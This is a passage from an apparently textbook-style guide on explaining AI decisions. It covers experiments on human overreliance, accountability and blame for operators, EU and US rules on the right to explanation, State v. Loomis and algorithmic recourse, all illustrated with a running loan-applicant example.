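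Bansal and colleagues found that for beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's chosen answer raised people's accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations helped people catch the system's mistakes. The researchers suggest that people could see most of those mistakes for themselves and so learned to rely on the system less. They also tried showing the evidence for both possible answers whenever the system's confidence was low. People then followed low-confidence advice less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

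Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together.

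Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone mattered more. Where people were better, the combination beat both (0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis tested this on two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time at each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. If they are right, people will find it harder to work well with AI systems as the systems improve, because operators will have less to add and more trouble telling where they can add it.

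The finding about explanations needs more caution because it averages many kinds of explanation and task, and results varied greatly between experiments. Some explanations may help while others do harm. Still, the average shows that a buyer should not assume a system's explanations will improve decisions.

### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers calculated how often people gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored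 between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On this measure, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to matter. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the model's answers more accurately, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. The questions had four options and most participants didn't know the subject, so realising that the model was probably wrong did not tell them which option was right. The officer in the 100-case example has an easier task, because rejecting a wrong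 "no" leaves only "yes".

Those models are now old, but newer experiments have reached similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but accuracy did not change significantly in any group. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones.

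About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 31% were with a neutral explanation. With the two persuasive styles, 22.5% and 23.8% were. That drop was not statistically significant, so it only weakly suggests that persuasion does harm. The most extreme style also slowed people down, and it may have put some of them off, because they followed it less than the neutral one.

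Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the combined advice. Others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, or a written explanation, or both. People who saw everything accepted right advice more often than those who saw only the combined advice (77.4% versus 67.8%), but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%). Their overall accuracy was higher (66.9% versus 61.8%).

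The fuller display therefore helped on average, but only because people more often followed advice that was more accurate than their own judgment. They would have reached 75% accuracy by accepting all of it. When the two conclusions agreed, people who could see them rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice, against 37.5% for people who could not. Yet the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Both conclusions also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. When the conclusions disagreed, showing them had no effect on what people did. An operator who sees "two checks passed" should therefore ask whether the checks are independent.

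### Making answers cheaper to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the operator check the AI's answer, and that most explanations fail to help because they do not. Their example is a person deciding whether a maze has a way out. If the AI answers "yes" without an explanation, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws a path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. The path need not show how the AI found its answer, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant here. An engineer who wants to repair the system does need a faithful explanation.

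Even in a maze, only some answers are easy to check. A valid path proves that there is a way out, but one blocked path doesn't rule out others. Highlighting the words or numbers that influenced a prediction usually gives an operator no way to check the prediction. For instance, the attributions for Ana's application show how the lender's rule treated her income and missed payment, but not whether she would repay the loan.

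Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 experimental results. In all five cases where they judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three a confidence figure alone was enough to produce the improvement. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. They also count a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, while Bansal and colleagues list what appears to be the same study as a failure.

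Experiments that vary the effort of checking are better evidence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, since checking the AI's path took about as much effort as solving the maze. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more, and people relied less on wrong advice when the researchers paid them more for right answers. This suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort. An operator with two minutes per case and no reward for catching mistakes will probably skip even a good explanation.

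Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such prompts, known as cognitive forcing functions, reduced reliance on wrong advice. But the prompts also reduced reliance on right advice, and people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In the 100-case example, a prompt that cut acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 30% would prevent 4 wrong decisions. If it also cut acceptance of right advice from 90% to 85%, it would cause 4 others, and the officer would do extra work without making fewer mistakes overall.

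### Choosing what to show

An organisation should first run the partnership test with plain advice. It can then add one kind of help at a time and record how often operators accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Ratings of trust or satisfaction cannot replace these measurements, because people may like an explanation that makes their decisions worse.

It is best to give operators a source when the answer depends on something they can look up. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. In Ana's case, the lender could link the missed payment to the credit record it came from, so the officer could check whether it was her old bank's mistake. The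 record would not show whether someone who really had missed a payment was likely to repay the loan.

When there is nothing to look up, a confidence estimate may help if it is lower for the cases the system gets wrong. Suppose the lender's system marks 20 of the 100 applications as uncertain and is right on 12 of these and on 68 of the other 80. An officer accepts the advice on the 80 and decides the 20 without it. If the officer gets 15 of the 20 right, the total is 83 correct decisions, one more than with plain advice. But the officer has to get more than 12 of the 20 right to do better than the system alone, and applications that are hard for the system may well be hard for a person too.

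The evidence for confidence estimates is mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which information about uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice or rely on it less, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on average. Confidence estimates are quick to read, and they did as well as explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. They are therefore a sensible default, which an explanation should have to outperform.

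An explanation is worth adding when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task, as with a path through a hard maze. It should be short and show the operator what to check. Explanations that only describe the system's reasoning are more useful in training, where operators have time to predict, compare and look for patterns in the mistakes.

Sometimes the operator should get no advice. If the officer could get 84 applications right alone, plain advice that lowers the score to 82 does harm, however accurate it looks. The lender could withhold the advice or show it only for the kinds of application where it has improved decisions. If the system is far better than the officer and no display helps the officer catch its mistakes, requiring the officer to approve each decision would add errors or add nothing, and the officer would still take the blame when the system fails. It would be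 better to give the officer work that people do better than the system, such as investigating disputed records. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance like this. On average, people and AI together did better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

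## Explaining decisions so that someone can be held to account

A loan officer who always follows the system's recommendation has little say in who gets a loan. But if a regulator asks who refused an applicant, the officer's name is on the file, and the people who chose the system's formula may never have to answer for the refusal.

The earlier definition of accountability, as a relationship in which an actor answers to an overseer, follows Bovens's definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough, even if no consequences can follow. Bovens disagrees, because the actor would then only be volunteering information. But the consequences needn't be punishments or come directly from the overseer. Ombudsmen usually can't force an agency to change, but they can expose mismanagement, and parliament can then press the minister.

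Bovens breaks the relationship into seven elements. At Ana's lender they might look like this:

| Element | At Ana's lender | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An actor and an overseer | The lender and a financial regulator | Law or contract |
| An obligation | The lender has to reply | Law or contract |
| Explanation and justification | Why the rule refused Ana, and why the rule is reasonable | An explanation of the model, plus evidence about who repays |
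| The actor's conduct | Choosing the inputs, the past loans and the cut-off | Records of human decisions |
| Questions | "Why does a missed payment cost three points?" | Access, and staff who can understand the reply |
| Judgement | Whether three points is defensible | A standard, such as discrimination law |
| Possible consequences | A fine, or an order to reconsider refused applicants | Legal powers |

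An explanation of the model fills only part of one row. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, explain why it can't supply the justification. An attribution might show that a model gives an input a large weight. The model has that weight because it produced accurate results in training, so the justification has to come from the people who chose the training data and decided the results were good enough. They also make trade-offs. The developers of a self-driving car may accept many false alarms so that the car misses fewer pedestrians. The lender made a similar choice when it set the cut-off at 5, since a lower one would mean more bad loans and a higher one would turn away more people who would have repaid. Ana's attributions don't show who made that choice or why.

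Publishing the formula wouldn't make the lender accountable either. Bovens calls transparency an important prerequisite for accountability, but nobody in particular has to scrutinise what an organisation publishes. Consulting customers before adopting the rule wouldn't count as accountability, because accountability concerns what the lender has already done.

### Finding someone to answer

Even with good records, an overseer may struggle to work out who should answer for a decision. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands". In Ana's case, her old bank reported the missed payment, a data scientist chose the past loans, a committee set the cut-off, and an officer signed the refusal. Some of these people may have since left their jobs.

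Bovens describes four ways to deal with this. The overseer can hold the whole organisation responsible, or make the person at the top answer and then question subordinates. It can also pick any member to answer for everyone, which is rarely fair except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest way to assign personal blame but takes the most evidence. In Ana's case, the regulator should probably start with the lender as a whole, so that nobody can end the inquiry by pointing to a colleague. The lender can then use its records to establish who did what.

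In the earlier test of accountability, a regulator asked who set the cut-off for Ana's refusal, and why. It can ask this about any past refusal, without waiting for a scandal, and should also request the inputs and the version of the rule used that day. Running that version on the same inputs should give the same score. The lender then has to defend the penalty for a missed payment with data on past loans. Finally, the regulator finds fault with something and checks whether the lender has to correct it. A lender that can reproduce the score but can't say why the cut-off is 5 fails the test, even though it has explained its model.

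### Keeping control and accountability together

Grote, Parker and Crowston, in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, argue that whoever is accountable for an AI system should also control it. By control they mean being able to understand, predict and influence what happens, which is broader than an engineer's ability to find and fix faults. They reason that control enables people to prevent bad outcomes and accountability motivates them to do so. An accountable person who lacks control can't prevent harm even if they want to, while someone who has control may pursue their own interests if nobody holds them accountable. A party can create both problems by keeping control and passing the accountability to somebody else, as a software vendor would if its contract made loan officers responsible for errors in scores they couldn't check.

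This is a theory, and its evidence comes mostly from research on people in ordinary jobs. Grote and colleagues cite a study in which accountability was less stressful for people with more autonomy at work. They also cite findings that accountability reduces biases in people's decisions only if they understand those biases. If that holds for AI, warning officers that they will answer for the system's mistakes won't help them catch mistakes they can't see.

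The theory is hard to apply when nobody has full control. Grote and colleagues think AI is approaching that point, because some systems keep learning during use and even their developers can't fully predict them. Their example is Google's image software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. Google reportedly responded by blocking the category, and outsiders couldn't tell whether its engineers couldn't find a better solution or just lacked the resources. Grote and colleagues propose that developers and users negotiate who controls what, and who answers for it, throughout the system's life.

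Accountability shouldn't always require full control, because then nobody would have to answer for the least controllable systems. The organisation that uses a system can at least decide whether to keep using it. The law also sometimes makes companies pay for harm they could not have prevented, partly to compensate victims. The case for tying accountability to control is much stronger for individual employees, who usually don't choose the system and may lose their jobs over its mistakes.

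### Blaming the operator

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology in a similar way, by absorbing the blame for a failure that the operator had limited power to prevent.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, and the reading the operators used instead was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that workers were trying to unclog when the accident began. Early news coverage mostly blamed human error.

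In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning that its wings lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But by then the plane was at such a steep angle that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the plane then crashes, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

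In May 2026, a Paris appeals court took a different view of the crash, convicting Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and finding them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). A lower court had cleared both companies in 2023, and the legal battle is expected to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The conviction shows that a court with enough time and evidence can look beyond the people at the controls, but it doesn't refute Elish, whose article is about public blame, not legal liability.

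In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in safety features, which might have braked in time, whenever its software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors never charged the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since police found that she had been streaming a television show. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a machine that rarely required her to intervene, and people do that badly.

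Elish also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Press reports blamed the computer. The overdoses came to light slowly, so investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of them. This is a good reason to preserve a system's records before anyone announces a cause. Before an organisation holds an operator accountable for a decision, it should check that the operator could have noticed the error, had time to act on it, and had permission to overrule the system.

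### A €10 phone contract

The most important European ruling on explanations arose from a dispute over a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. An Austrian phone company refused the contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rates people's creditworthiness.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrets law exempted it from saying more. It had already told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand the score. The decision was final, but the firm gave her nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce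 it, the city replied that the firm had already done what the law required.

CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check that the information was true, the firm would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want such a check, because the information CK had received suggested very good credit standing, yet the firm had actually judged that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

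The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what CK was entitled to know. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. Its main purpose is to let people contest a decision or give their point of view, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons.

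The firm therefore had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the firm from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the actual assessment differed from the one the firm had described to her, the firm would have to explain the difference too.

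The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. A description of a proxy model that usually gives the same answers would probably not meet it. For Ana, the lender could satisfy much of the ruling by telling her which data it used and that an extra €10,000 of income, or no missed payments, would have been enough for approval. The ruling gives her a right to learn the procedure but doesn't require the lender to show that it is a good one, so the lender would not have to justify the three-point penalty for a missed payment.

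The ruling is less clear about how CK could check what the firm told her. She has a right to see her own data and confirm that they are correct, but the judges did not adopt the expert's list or give her a general right to other people's scores. If the firm claims secrecy, the authority or court has to check instead, and it can often start without the formula. In CK's case, the first sign of trouble was that someone with apparently excellent credit had failed a €10 test.

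The case is a discouraging example of accountability. CK had a right to an explanation, an authority that supported her and a final court decision in her favour, yet more than five years later judges were still working out what the firm had to tell her. The judgment against the firm had no practical consequences for years.

The right is also limited to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so Ana's lender might argue that it doesn't apply if a loan officer signed the refusal. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held in 2023 that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, so the right may apply even with the officer's signature.

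### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also contains duties to explain, which apply even when a decision isn't fully automated. They cover "high-risk" systems, including those listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that these include systems for evaluating whether people are creditworthy. Three of the Act's articles matter most here. In them, a "provider" is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses it, such as Ana's lender.

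| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider, to the deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret and use its output properly, with instructions covering its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output |
| 14 | Mainly the provider, through the system's design | A system that people can oversee effectively, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the habit of over-relying on it, overriding it and stopping it |
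| 86 | The deployer, to the affected person | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the main elements of the decision |

Operators such as loan officers, rather than outside overseers with power over the lender, will often carry out the "human oversight" that Article 14 requires. The article could therefore create the scapegoats that Elish describes. A separate article reduces this risk by requiring deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But even a trained officer who can override a score may not be able to tell which scores are wrong, as the experiments on over-reliance suggest.

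Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. But it applies only to the systems in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure such as power and water. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Ana would have to look to the GDPR first if the lender's decision was fully automated.

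In July 2026, the EU postponed much of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. The rest of the Act mostly kept its general start date of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amending regulation doesn't mention it. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a privacy think tank's guide to the new dates, doesn't discuss it.

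It is therefore unsettled whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027. The argument that they can is that the EU named the provisions it was postponing, Article 86 wasn't among them, and anyone can look up which systems are in Annex III. The argument against is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections.

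The amended rule on older systems is a further obstacle. Under Article 111, the Act applies to operators (including providers and deployers) of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the systems' designs change significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would keep Article 86 from applying to any system now in use until at least December 2027, and for longer if nobody redesigns it. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their systems into line. The case against using Article 86 early therefore looks stronger, though a court could decide otherwise. If Ana's lender refused her today, she would be safer relying on the GDPR. A points rule as simple as her lender's also may not count as AI under the Act.

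The AI Act's enforcement powers come closer to Bovens's full definition of accountability than its explanation duties do. The European Union's July regulation lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies within its remit to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. The office can make them keep documents, and its inspectors can question staff. Companies that give incorrect or misleading information face fines. During an inspection, the office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company gives correct explanations.

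These powers mainly cover systems that a corporate group builds on its own general-purpose models, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Ana's lender would ordinarily answer to a national authority. According to FPF's guide, published in the summer of 2026, several countries had not yet appointed the authorities they needed. A right to an explanation is much less useful without a working authority to enforce it.

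### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before the current debate about AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days. It must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet internal standards. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision, so the argument about the officer's signature doesn't arise in American law.

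Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be the ones it actually used, even if an applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, but the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. For lenders that use a scoring system, it suggests choosing reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for all applicants or the average for those who scored at or just above the cut-off.

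The reasons on Ana's notice depend on whom the lender compares her with. Compared with the average applicant, she lost points for her missed payment, her income and her time at her address, so the lender could list all three. But suppose that people who only just qualify have, on average, the same income and time at their address as Ana, no missed payments, and three credit lines. They score 6 − 0 − 3 + 2 = 5. Compared with them, Ana loses points only for the missed payment, so it would be the only reason on her notice. Both notices would be accurate, and both methods are acceptable under the commentary.

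Such a notice can also give her very little information. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and under the commentary it can state "length of residence" as a reason without adding the word "short". Ana wouldn't learn from that reason how much longer she would have had to stay, but she would from the kind of counterfactual explanation suggested in CK's case. However, Ana would get her reasons routinely, while CK had to spend years in court.

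The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that a lender can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse for giving vague reasons. That was guidance, which an agency can withdraw, but neither the Act nor Regulation B contains an exception for complex models. An applicant who doesn't get proper reasons can sue for any losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Like the GDPR, these rules give people an account of the decision but don't make the lender justify the weight it gave each factor. A lender may have to defend its criteria in a separate discrimination claim.

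### State v. Loomis

Criminal courts usually hold others to account, but in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, the sentencing court had itself relied on a system it could not examine. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

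Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and public records that went into them. He couldn't see how COMPAS turned that information into scores, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. He argued that this violated his right to be sentenced based on accurate information. He also objected that COMPAS predicts from data about groups, and that it took his sex into account.

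The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had been able to check the information about himself, and that the judge had other reasons and would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry warnings to the judge, including that the method is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about COMPAS classifying too many minority offenders as high risk.

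The requirement to give independent reasons keeps the judge answerable for the sentence, and a higher court can review those reasons. The warnings are weaker protection because a judge learns from them that a score might be wrong, but not whether this one is or how much to discount it. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog-breed classifiers, a general warning without an explanation didn't lower people's median rating of a defective model. Judges are in a different position from those participants, but they have no better way to act on a general warning.

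Loomis invoked his constitutional right to due process, while CK had a right to information under a specific law, but the courts also treated secrecy differently. In Europe, a company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to an authority or court, which can then check it in confidence. In Wisconsin, the sentence stood although no judge had examined the method. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. Her colleagues had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief in the case.

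## Explaining decisions so that affected people can respond

Loomis could have pointed out a mistake in the answers and records behind his risk score. But because the method was secret, he couldn't argue that it gave one answer too much weight or find out what would have lowered his score. Ana might want to do any of these three things after being refused, and each requires different information.

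She can change her circumstances and apply again (recourse), challenge the refusal (contestation), or join others in trying to change the rule, for instance by pressing the lender to drop the address term. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse concerns a future decision and contestation a past one. Someone seeking recourse also takes the rule as given, unlike someone campaigning to change it.

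| Response | Ana's question | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | "What can I change so that you approve me?" | A change within her power that would be enough, and how long she has to make it |
| Contestation | "Is this decision wrong?" | The data about her, the rule, the reasons for it, and who can reverse the decision |
| Changing the rule with others | "Is this rule fair to people like me?" | How the rule affects whole groups, and who can change it |

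If the lender tells Ana that €10,000 more income would have been enough, that helps her with recourse but not with finding out whether her missed payment is real or whether renters in general do worse.

### The case for a right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that powerful organisations owe people explanations, whether or not they use AI. She bases this on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to represent their interests to those who decide about them, plan around an organisation's rules, and get mistakes corrected. This ability matters most when people can't realistically avoid the organisation. Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial* lacks it. He never learns the charge against him, so he could not have avoided the offence and cannot defend himself.

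This interest can support a right only if explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden. One alternative is to give people evidence of unfair treatment and let them complain. Vredenburgh responds to this proposal with the case of Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skill jobs after he took personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination against people with bipolar disorder, which Behm had, and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they couldn't learn from a score alone why an employer thought the test was relevant.

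Vredenburgh therefore thinks people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it to challenge a decision or influence the rule. To plan, they need to know the rule and general facts about what leads to the outcome it rewards, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. She accepts that personal advice for everyone would cost too much. Organisations would instead describe their rules in general terms, and experts similar to welfare caseworkers would help people use the descriptions for free. She thinks the right to explanation forbids using a high-stakes system that hands out harms or entitlements if nobody can explain how to comply with its rules.

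Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) raise the objection that seems hardest to answer. They accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy but argue that it can't ground a general right. To serve that interest, an explanation has to be true and open to independent checking. But in some decisions nobody can list the criteria in advance, and requiring such explanations makes those decisions less accurate. An employer who has to give every rejected candidate checkable reasons might, for example, rely on exam grades, ignore a well-founded impression of someone's work, and so pass over better candidates.

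This is a good reason to limit the right, but it applies much less to Ana's lender, which already uses four fixed inputs and would lose no accuracy by stating them. Vredenburgh also asks only for a general description of the rules. The main disagreement is about complex models that no short description fits. For these, Vredenburgh would sometimes give up accuracy, while Cordasco and Véliz would require grounds for doing so other than self-advocacy, such as fairness or legality.

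Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated decisions have the kind of reasons an explanation should give. A bank might refuse a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. That history might matter because it shows responsible borrowing or only because it correlates with wealth, and an automated system has no reasons of its own for using it. Taylor suggests judging such systems by their outcomes. But the bank chose to use the system and can explain that choice, and good outcomes overall wouldn't help Ana discover a mistake in her own file. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision. They consider such cases too rare to support a right, a claim that depends partly on how often they occur.

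### Finding the cheapest change

Researchers usually treat recourse as an optimisation problem. Let x be Ana's current data, δ a change to them, A(x) the set of changes she could actually make, and f the lender's rule. Her recourse is the solution to:

minimise cost(δ) over all δ in A(x), subject to f(x + δ) = approve

If no change in A(x) leads to approval, Ana has no recourse. A change can alter several inputs at once. Ana needs two more points, which she could get by closing one credit line and staying at her address for one more year.

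Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) started much of this work with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without making companies reveal their models. Their method searches for an imaginary applicant x′ who resembles the real one but gets the desired result, by minimising:

λ × (score of x′ − desired score)² + distance between x and x′

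The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the search raises λ until the score is close enough. Distance is the sum of the changes in each input, each divided by how much people typically differ on that input. Suppose applicants typically differ by €10,000 in income, one missed payment, one credit line and four years at an address. For Ana, earning €10,000 more is a distance of 1, as is having no missed payments. Closing both credit lines is a distance of 2, and staying two more years at her address is only 0.5. By this measure, the closest counterfactual is the one that requires her to wait two years.

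This formula has no A(x), so it can also recommend something impossible. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) added feasibility constraints in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. Somebody first marks each input as fixed, changeable, or changeable in one direction only. For rules that add up weighted inputs, like the lender's, their method then finds the easiest feasible change or proves that none exists. If Ana needs the money within three months and can't get a large pay rise by then, her only option is to close both credit lines. If she had missed two payments, her score would be 0 and closing both lines would raise it only to 2, leaving her no recourse in that time. A lender could run the same check on everyone it refuses and count those without recourse.

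In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan identify four assumptions behind this kind of advice:

- A change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. "€10,000 more income" could mean a promotion, a second job or a move to another city.
- The spread of the data is enough to compare the difficulty of different changes. Ana's two-year wait shows how badly this can fail.
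- The change won't affect the rest of the person's life. If Ana closes her credit lines, she may have nothing to fall back on when her car breaks down.
- The model stays the same, never penalises someone for going further in the recommended direction, and gives only a yes or a no. A real lender might approve Ana at a higher interest rate.

A lender could give Ana better advice if it knew more about her life, but she would have to give up some privacy.

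Changing one input can also change another. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) give the example of a bank that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in savings falls $25,000 short. If savings stay fixed, as ordinary counterfactual advice assumes, the applicant needs a $25,000 raise. But if people save 30 cents of each extra dollar they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough for approval.

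For Ana the correction could go the other way. If she moves to another city for a job that pays €10,000 more, she gains two points for income but loses two for her address, so her score stays at 3 and the lender refuses her again. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort rather than the closest set of data, and use a causal model to work out what else the action would change. But in a related 2020 paper, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true causal equations, and a lender is very unlikely to know them.

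### Which of Ana's options are worth taking

An action can raise Ana's score without making her any more likely to repay.

| Option | Can she do it? | Would it make repayment likelier? |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 more income | Perhaps, if she finds a better job without moving | Yes, because she would have more money each month |
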